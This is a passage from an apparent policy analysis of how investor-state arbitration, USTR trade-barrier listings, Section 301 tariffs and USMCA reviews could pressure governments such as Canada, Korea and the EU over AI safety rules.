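| United States | None under the USMCA | Only through a subsidiary in a treaty country, or a contract with the government |
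| Japan | CPTPP | Open |
| United Kingdom | CPTPP | Probably open since September 2026 |
| South Korea | 2015 trade agreement with Canada | Open |
| China | Investment treaty in force since October 2014 | Open |
| France and most other EU countries | Investment court in Canada's agreement with the EU | Closed until every EU country has ratified the agreement |

Claims by Chinese investors under Canada's investment treaty with China have received little attention in discussions of AI. Several of the strongest models with downloadable weights come from Chinese companies. Canada cannot end the treaty before October 2029, and investments made before it ends would stay protected for another 15 years. But a company that only publishes its model online and has no business in Canada has no investment for the treaty to protect.

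An American developer could sue through a British subsidiary only if the subsidiary did substantial business in Britain, a condition described in Law Business Research's *The Investment Treaty Arbitration Review* (2023), and also owned the Canadian investment itself. An American parent that owned both its London and Toronto offices directly would therefore have no claim.

The timing of a reorganisation would also matter. The arbitrators in the Australian case threw out the claim because Philip Morris had reorganised after the government announced its plan. Canada publishes plans of coming regulations, which would help it make a similar argument. If the example rule appeared in such a plan in April 2027 and an American developer moved its Toronto office under a British company that June, Canada could argue that the dispute was already foreseeable. A developer that had made the change in 2024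 for tax reasons would be in a much stronger position.

Moehlecke and colleagues note that investors can often also bring claims under arbitration clauses in their contracts with governments. If Ottawa signs an agreement with an American developer to build a data centre, its lawyers should check that the arbitration clause does not also cover later safety rules.

In Mexico, American developers can still bring claims under the USMCA. Unless they have a government contract in one of a few sectors such as energy and telecommunications, they can claim only for discrimination or outright seizure of property, and they must normally try the Mexican courts first for up to 30 months. They would have very little to argue against a Mexican version of the example rule that treated all developers alike.

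### The tobacco clause, and whether AI needs one

The Australian and Uruguayan cases were still pending when governments negotiated the TPP. Health groups wanted tobacco excluded from the agreement entirely, and Malaysia proposed something close to that. The compromise was Article 29.5, now part of the CPTPP, which lets governments block investor claims against tobacco control measures, including claims already pending.

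The clause defines tobacco control broadly, covering the manufacture, packaging, advertising and sale of tobacco products, as well as related inspections and reporting duties. But it applies only to claims by investors, so another government could still bring a case against a packaging law, as Honduras and others did at the WTO.

Some later treaties bar claims over more than tobacco. According to Sydney Business Insights, the 2019 investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong also bars claims over several health programmes and over decisions of Australia's gene-technology regulator. *The CPTPP* (Trew, Tienhaara and colleagues, 2024) describes proposals for similar clauses on climate policy and fossil fuels.

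The main reason to add an AI clause to the CPTPP is the threat of a lawsuit, since Canada would probably win a case over the example rule anyway. Australia and Uruguay also won, but only after four to six years. A clause like Article 29.5 would let Canada end the case almost at once and would make threatening letters much less effective.

There are good arguments against copying the tobacco clause directly. Governments agree that they want people to smoke less, but most of them want more AI. AI is also part of products from cars to accounting software, so a clause covering every AI measure would let a government favour its own companies in the name of safety. Sydney Business Insights adds that the need for such exceptions suggests the general protections for public-interest rules don't work. If negotiators named tobacco and AI as exceptions, a lawyer could argue that rules on pesticides or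 banking deserved less protection.

A narrower clause would meet most of these objections. It could cover only rules that require developers to test advanced models, report incidents or submit to inspection, and only if they apply equally to domestic and foreign companies. The example rule would qualify. A ban on a single foreign model might not, and the model's developer would keep the right to argue that Canada had singled it out.

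Amending the CPTPP would require every member's agreement, but there are easier methods. The commission of ministers that runs the agreement can issue interpretations that bind arbitrators, so it could declare that equal testing and reporting duties do not amount to expropriation. Canada could also block investor claims with one country at a time by signing a side letter, a short separate agreement, as New Zealand and Australia have done with each other and with Britain. Canada had no such letter with any CPTPP member in July 2024, according to Trew and colleagues, who urged it to demand one from Britain before accepting British membership. A letter with Britain would also prevent American developers from bringing claims through London subsidiaries, at least if they have no similar subsidiary in Japan or Singapore.

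## Pressure outside the treaties: barrier lists, tariffs and bilateral deals

The US government can press a foreign government to change a rule without showing that anyone broke a treaty. An American AI company that dislikes the example rule only has to persuade the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) that the rule hurts American business. USTR can then put the rule on a public list, raise it in negotiations or threaten tariffs over it. No panel checks at any of these steps whether the complaint is sound.

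### The yearly list of barriers

By 31 March each year, USTR must send the President and Congress its National Trade Estimate, a country-by-country report on foreign trade barriers. Other agencies and American embassies help prepare it (USTR, 2026). The 2026 edition covers 63 trading partners and drew 167 public submissions (JETRO's *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026)). It runs to more than 500 pages, over a third longer than the year before, and one senior American negotiator calls the report the "encyclopedia of bad behavior" (Agri-Pulse's *Annual trade barrier report reflects US trade pivot, offers clues on negotiations* (2026)).

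USTR defines a trade barrier loosely, as laws, policies or practices that "distort or undermine fair competition" (quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report*). This can describe almost any rule that costs an exporter money. Listing a rule as a barrier has no legal effect, but according to CCIA (2026), the computer industry association, the listings set USTR's priorities for negotiation and enforcement over the following year.

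CCIA sent USTR its own list for the next edition on 28 October 2026. It sorted 778 barriers in 76 countries into 12 themes, including platform rules, data localisation, digital taxes and "emerging challenges to AI development". On AI, CCIA's announcement singled out changes to copyright law that limit what American companies can train on, and did not mention safety testing. The total counts objections regardless of their severity, so a tax on search engines and a customs form may each count as one.

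ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, also filed comments, asking USTR to treat the EU's AI Act as a trade barrier. It estimated that each European law it named, including the AI Act, directly costs major American technology firms more than $100 million a year. Public Citizen objected in its *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* that USTR's list of barriers is "a value judgment" about public policy and goes well beyond rules that openly discriminate against American firms.

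The AI Act was already on the list in 2025, which the industry group NetChoice (2025) welcomed, and it appeared again in 2026. *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*, a critical reading by Public Citizen's trade director (St. Louis, 2026), found AI policies from five other jurisdictions in the 2026 edition. USTR's complaints about those were largely about support for local industry, including Japan's subsidies for domestic AI computing and purchasing rules in Korea and Ecuador. The Korean chapter has a new section on AI infrastructure, in which USTR objects to the terms of the science ministry's May 2025 tender for advanced chips (The Asia Business Daily, *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*, 2026). Judging by these accounts, the EU's Act is the only broad AI safety law among the six, and USTR's usual worry about AI abroad is that governments will favour their own companies.

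The list's contents depend heavily on who is in office. In 2024 the Biden administration dropped many long-standing objections to digital rules, and a year later the Trump administration put most of them back. According to JETRO's analysis, the 2026 edition added objections to competition laws modelled on the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms treat their rivals and customers.

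Being on the list often changes nothing. The 2026 edition still includes REACH, the EU's limits on growth hormones and Canada's plastics policy, all of which had survived years of American complaints. But St. Louis also describes how the United States persuaded Chile to drop a plan to regulate single-use plastic in bottles.

The list would be slow to include the example rule. CCIA submitted its filing in October, about five months before the list was published. If Canada published its draft in January 2027, companies would have missed the filing window for that year's edition. Their objections would first appear in March 2028, more than eight months after the rule took effect. The American embassy in Ottawa could report the draft sooner, and a large developer can call USTR directly, so the list is better understood as a record of complaints than as the only way to raise them.

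### Section 301

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets USTR investigate a foreign practice and respond with tariffs. Any interested person can petition for a case, and USTR has 45 days to decide whether to open one. It can also open a case without a petition. It must ask the foreign government for consultations, and it normally has 12 months to reach a decision.

If a foreign practice breaks a trade agreement, USTR generally has to respond. It may also respond to a practice that it considers "unreasonable" and a burden on American commerce, even if the practice violates no international legal right of the United States. USTR used this power in November 2026, when it found the industrial practices of 14 economies unreasonable because they led to excess manufacturing capacity (USTR (2026)).

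The same document can be used in both procedures. In October 2025 the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wrote to USTR for the barrier list, and its letter later became an exhibit in the file of a Section 301 petition about Korea's treatment of the online retailer Coupang. CTA lists "good regulatory practices" as a category of barrier, so American companies now use the vocabulary of Chapter 28 against countries that never signed such a chapter.

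USTR can also use the law as a threat before opening a case. In December 2025 it warned that the United States could impose fees or restrictions on European service companies in response to the EU's digital rules. It named DHL, SAP and Mistral AI, among others, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Mistral, a French developer of large AI models, had nothing to do with how the EU treated Google. Most exporters would be similarly uninvolved if Washington responded to a digital rule with tariffs on goods. Targeting uninvolved companies is effective because carmakers and winemakers, for example, then lobby their own government to settle a dispute over digital rules.

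A Section 301 tariff may be illegal under trade agreements. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled against the Section 301 tariffs that the first Trump administration had imposed on China. The United States appealed to the defunct Appellate Body, and the tariffs stayed in place.

### The reciprocal trade agreements

In April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs, eventually between 10 and 41 percent, on goods from nearly every country. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which did not require an investigation or a hearing. Governments that wanted a lower rate had to negotiate. By the end of March 2026, USTR counted nine signed Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan. It also had looser framework deals with the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and several others.

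The digital promises in these agreements are mostly one-sided. According to JETRO's analysis, the most prominent are to protect source code and not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. Under its agreement, signed in October 2025, Malaysia must also refrain from measures that discriminate against American digital services, and must consult the United States before signing a digital trade agreement with another country that would jeopardise essential American interests. The USMCA has no comparable duty to consult. If Canada accepted such a clause, Washington could ask for a say in Canada's digital agreement with the EU, which may contain a looser source-code rule than the USMCA's.

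The Nation Thailand (2026) reported that Thailand's framework with the United States also includes a brief commitment to strengthen Thai regulatory practices. This is far less detailed than the thirteen pages of Chapter 28. It could help an American negotiator who wants Thailand to consult longer on a draft AI rule, but it doesn't set a minimum consultation period.

Promises to accept American approvals could constrain AI rules more. In its 2025 framework, Indonesia agreed to accept marketing authorisations from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices. If Indonesia later required its own safety tests for AI that reads X-rays, an American manufacturer with FDA authorisation could argue that Indonesia had already agreed to let the device in. The promise does not cover chatbots and other online services, and none of the digital promises described here would forbid a rule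 like Canada's that treated all developers alike.

The United States also enforces these agreements differently from the older treaties. Under the Malaysian agreement, if the United States decides that Malaysia has not complied and consultations fail, it can reimpose the reciprocal tariff without a panel ruling on the dispute.

### What the Supreme Court took away

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency law does not let a president impose tariffs. The President ended the tariffs four days later, and the government had to start refunding importers. This undermined the reciprocal agreements, including the one Indonesia had signed the day before the ruling. Partners had made promises in return for a lower rate on a tariff that no longer existed, and the penalty for breaking those promises was the return of the same unlawful tariff.

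Some governments reconsidered their deals after the ruling, and the consultancy BDO (2026) described the American framework with India as on hold. In the barrier list it published five weeks after the ruling, USTR praised the agreements but did not explain how it would continue the negotiations, according to JETRO's analysis. The President's 2026 trade agenda still aimed to turn the framework deals into finished agreements (*USTR Releases the President's 2026 Trade Policy Agenda* (2026), from the law firm Wiley).

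The administration has since rebuilt most of its leverage under other laws. It imposed a 10 percent surcharge under Section 122 of the Trade Act, which can last only 150 days unless Congress extends it. In March USTR opened Section 301 cases against 60 economies for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour, and against 16 over excess capacity. When the surcharge expired on 24 July, tariffs of at least 10 percent over forced labour replaced it for about 60 trading partners.

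| Route | Does Washington have to show a treaty breach? | Time needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA panel | Yes | About twenty months before retaliation in the corn case | The panel's ruling |
| Emergency tariffs of 2025 | No | Days | The Supreme Court ended them |
| Section 122 surcharge | No | Days | Expires after 150 days unless Congress extends it |
| Section 301, forced labour | No | About four months | Investigation and hearings; importers can sue |
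| Section 301, excess capacity | No | At least ten months | The same |

A president can therefore no longer lawfully answer an AI rule within days by imposing a tariff on a single country. But four months is still much faster than a panel. The example rule has six months between draft and effect in the January 2027 calendar, so USTR could open a case when the draft appeared and have tariffs ready before the rule took effect.

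### Korea: an AI law and three platform bills

South Korea has an AI safety law and an open dispute with Washington over digital rules, so it is a good place to look at whether the dispute has affected the law.

Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Companies must label AI-generated content, and those that offer "high-impact" systems, in fields such as health and hiring, have further duties. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in Korea. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

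American companies welcomed the grace period, but Korean ones had asked for it too. Shortly before the law took effect, almost none of about a hundred Korean AI start-ups surveyed felt ready to comply. The law also kept the duty to appoint a representative, which falls only on foreign companies and would have been an obvious thing to remove if American pressure had shaped it. The grace period therefore looks like a response mainly to domestic concerns.

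Washington's complaints are mostly about other rules. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, Korea promised that its digital laws, including those on online platforms and network fees, would not discriminate against American companies. A year later, American business groups wrote to USTR about three pending bills. According to 정 (2026), in *美 추가 관세 발표 임박⋯韓 '15% 상한' 지켜질까* on the Korean site iNews24, the bills would regulate dealings between platforms and the businesses that use them, amend the telecommunications law, and limit the fees of food-delivery apps. CCIA published its *Letter to USTR on Pending Korean Legislation* on 2 November 2026. Eighteen Republican members of Congress also wrote, saying that Korea's digital rules could cost the American economy up to $525 billion over ten years. That averages $52.5 billion a year, not far below the value of all US goods exports to Korea, so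 the estimate deserves considerable scepticism.

The evidence of discrimination is also weaker than it looks. Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators*, calculated for the Washington think tank ITIF that Korea's competition authority fined American companies 21 times as much on average as Korean ones between 2016 and 2025. Without fines for abuse of a dominant position, which made up 87 percent of the American total, the ratio fell to three. But Korea calculates these fines from a company's sales, and the American companies that come before the authority include some of the largest in the world. A few very large fines, such as the one of about 1 trillion won on the chip designer Qualcomm in 2016, can dominate an average. To show bias, the study would need to compare companies of similar size that committed similar offences.

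In late November 2026, Politico reported that USTR was considering a Section 301 investigation of digital rules in Korea, the EU and Australia (정), but USTR had not announced a case. Separately, USTR had proposed adding up to 2.5 percentage points for excess capacity to Korea's 12.5 percent forced-labour tariff, which would bring the total to the 15 percent ceiling the two countries had agreed (The Korea Times, *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling*, 2026). USTR would take comments on the proposal until 5 January and hold hearings from 25 January.

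However, USTR warned that the rate could rise to 25 percent if consultations failed or Korea did not meet its commitments (Lee 2026, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*). If those commitments include the digital promises of November 2025, a tariff that USTR justified by citing steel and petrochemical capacity could enforce a promise about platforms. Seoul said it would defend the ceiling and keep its main industrial policies.

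The pressure has probably delayed the platform bills. JETRO's analysis describes USTR's efforts to discourage Korea from copying the Digital Markets Act, and leaders of Korea's governing party cited the tariff talks when they put off platform legislation in the summer of 2025. Domestic opposition had already weakened the idea. In September 2024, before Trump returned to office, Korea's competition authority dropped its plan to designate dominant platforms in advance after objections from Korean internet companies and others. In July 2026, Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, went to Washington to tell US Trade Representative Greer, ten members of Congress and companies including Google and Apple that Korean digital policy does not single out any country's firms (박 (2026), in *美 301조 후속조치 앞두고…여한구, 워싱턴서 '통상 외교전'*).

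These pressures have not yet visibly affected the AI Basic Act, perhaps because the law costs companies little, with a maximum fine of $20,000. That could change after the grace period. USTR decides what a Section 301 case covers, so it could include an AI law in a case about "digital rules."

### The EU's postponed duties

American pressure may have contributed to the EU's decision to postpone part of the AI Act. USTR listed the Act as a barrier in March 2025. In August, the EU and the United States promised in a joint statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". In November, the Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk systems, and the Financial Times reported beforehand that Brussels had been discussing changes to the Act with the Trump administration.

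The domestic causes were at least as strong. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish the Act's technical standards by April 2025, but the standards were far from done. A company selling AI that screens job applicants would have had to comply in August 2026 with general requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, with no standard yet specifying how to test for them. Several member states were also late in appointing authorities to enforce the rules.

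European industry also wanted the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, which the Commission refused at the time. France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules on 18 November, the day before the Commission published its proposal. The background to all this was Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology. The digital-rights advocates Chander and Rodelli, in an analysis summarised by the EU AI Act Newsletter, attributed the softening of the Act to competition with the United States over AI, the Commission's deregulation agenda and growing militarisation. Competition with American companies is distinct from pressure by the American government and would have existed under any president.

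Parliament and the member states accepted the delay but replaced the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed dates of December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that Parliament also wanted lighter duties for products that other EU laws already cover. That change mostly helps European makers of machinery and medical equipment.

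The best evidence about what caused the postponement is that the EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers and most resemble the example rule. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code of practice that explains these duties. The Commission published the code in July anyway, and the duties started on time in August. Its power to fine developers of these models began in August 2026. If American pressure had been the main cause of the postponement, the EU would probably have postponed these duties.

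The Digital Markets Act supports the same conclusion, because the United States has pressed harder on it than on any other European law. In April 2026 Greer said talks with the Commission about the law were taking place "really for the first time ever" (quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026)). In May his office welcomed European progress on cutting tariffs but said Brussels also had to deal with regulatory matters (Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026)). On 21 July American lawmakers urged a Section 301 case (Stanciuc's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026)). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million.

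Greer responded the same day, calling the EU's approach to American technology firms "increasingly aggressive" (USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026)). Trump then promised an investigation and new tariffs (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026)), though any case would take months (Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*). Four months later, Politico reported that USTR was still considering the investigation.

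American pressure probably had some effect. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, and Alphabet's fine was about a quarter of 1 percent of its turnover. The Commission may have kept it low to avoid a larger dispute, or may have thought it proportionate. Most likely, the AI Act would have been delayed somewhat without Washington, because the standards were not ready, and the threat of tariffs made a longer delay easier to agree. The first fine on an American company under the Act's general-purpose AI rules will be a clearer test of how much this pressure matters.

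As with REACH, foreign objections seem to have had the most effect where European industry shared them. European manufacturers wanted the high-risk rules delayed. But few European companies will suffer if the EU enforces testing duties against the largest American developers, and some European companies compete with those developers.

### The USMCA's yearly reviews

The USMCA expires on 1 July 2036 unless all three governments agree to extend it for another 16 years. At the first joint review, on 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico agreed to extend it, but the United States refused. Barron Esper and Sands (2026), in *USMCA review reviewed*, still called the review a procedural success because the governments met and followed the steps in the treaty.

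The agreement remains in force unchanged after the refusal, including Chapter 28, the source-code rule and the panels. The three governments must now review it every year, and they can agree to the extension at any review. Each can still leave on six months' notice. In *The United States Has Opted Not to Extend the USMCA*, a set of comments from the Washington think tank CSIS, Marroquin Bitar expects the damage to be plants that companies never build while they wait. Juan Carlos Baker, a former Mexican deputy trade minister writing in the same set, thinks Washington prefers leverage to certainty.

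A dispute under Chapter 28 requires a pattern of failures and a panel. But at a yearly review, the United States can raise any Canadian policy, including an act of Parliament that the chapter doesn't cover, and make the extension depend on it. Canada would have to weigh a new AI rule against certainty for its car industry each July.

Washington's known digital demands on Canada do not concern AI safety. Greer told Congress in December 2025 that the obstacles to an extension included Canada's Online Streaming Act, which makes streaming services support Canadian content, and its Online News Act, which makes large platforms pay news publishers. According to St. Louis, the 2026 barrier list also includes complaints about Canadian privacy law and digital taxation. Canada has no binding rule on advanced AI for the United States to object to. Digital demands on Mexico are less visible. CSIS's *The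 Next Phase of USMCA* lists Mexican energy and investment, along with Canadian dairy and lumber, as the issues that Republicans in Congress want resolved.

One of these demands has already succeeded. In 2024 Canada introduced a 3 percent tax on large digital companies' revenue from Canadian users. The Biden administration requested consultations under the USMCA that August but never asked for a panel. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. On 29 June Canada announced that it would repeal it. Ministers had resisted Canadian business groups' opposition to the tax for years, but they gave way to Washington in two days. This is the clearest example here of the effect of a threat. Canada gained little from the concession, because the trade deal that the two governments hoped to reach by 21 July did not follow.

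The tax was worth money to Canada, whereas the example rule would mostly protect against an accident that may never happen, so the rule would be even easier to give up. If Washington threatened a 2.5 percent tariff on a quarter of Canada's roughly $400 billion in annual exports to the United States, the tariff would come to $2.5 billion a year. If Canadian exporters absorbed half of it, Canada would lose $1.25 billion a year. The rule had a net benefit of $300 million a year on the figures used earlier to weigh an investor's claim, so the expected loss would exceed that benefit if the threat had more than a 24 percent chance of being carried out.

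Most of that benefit would go to people outside Canada. If Canada's share of avoided losses were 2 percent, it would gain $10 million a year from the rule, and a 1 in 100 chance of the tariff would make the rule a net loss for Canada. No treaty duty creates a comparable incentive, because a panel's penalty has to match the trade lost to the breach, while Section 301 sets no such limit for conduct that USTR merely finds unreasonable.

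Canada could make a threat less likely by adopting the rule together with Britain, Japan or the EU, so that Washington would have to threaten several partners at once. It could also copy the rule's threshold and reporting deadlines from California's SB 53, which would make it awkward for USTR to call them unreasonable. This second defence has been weaker since December 2025, when a presidential order told federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws.
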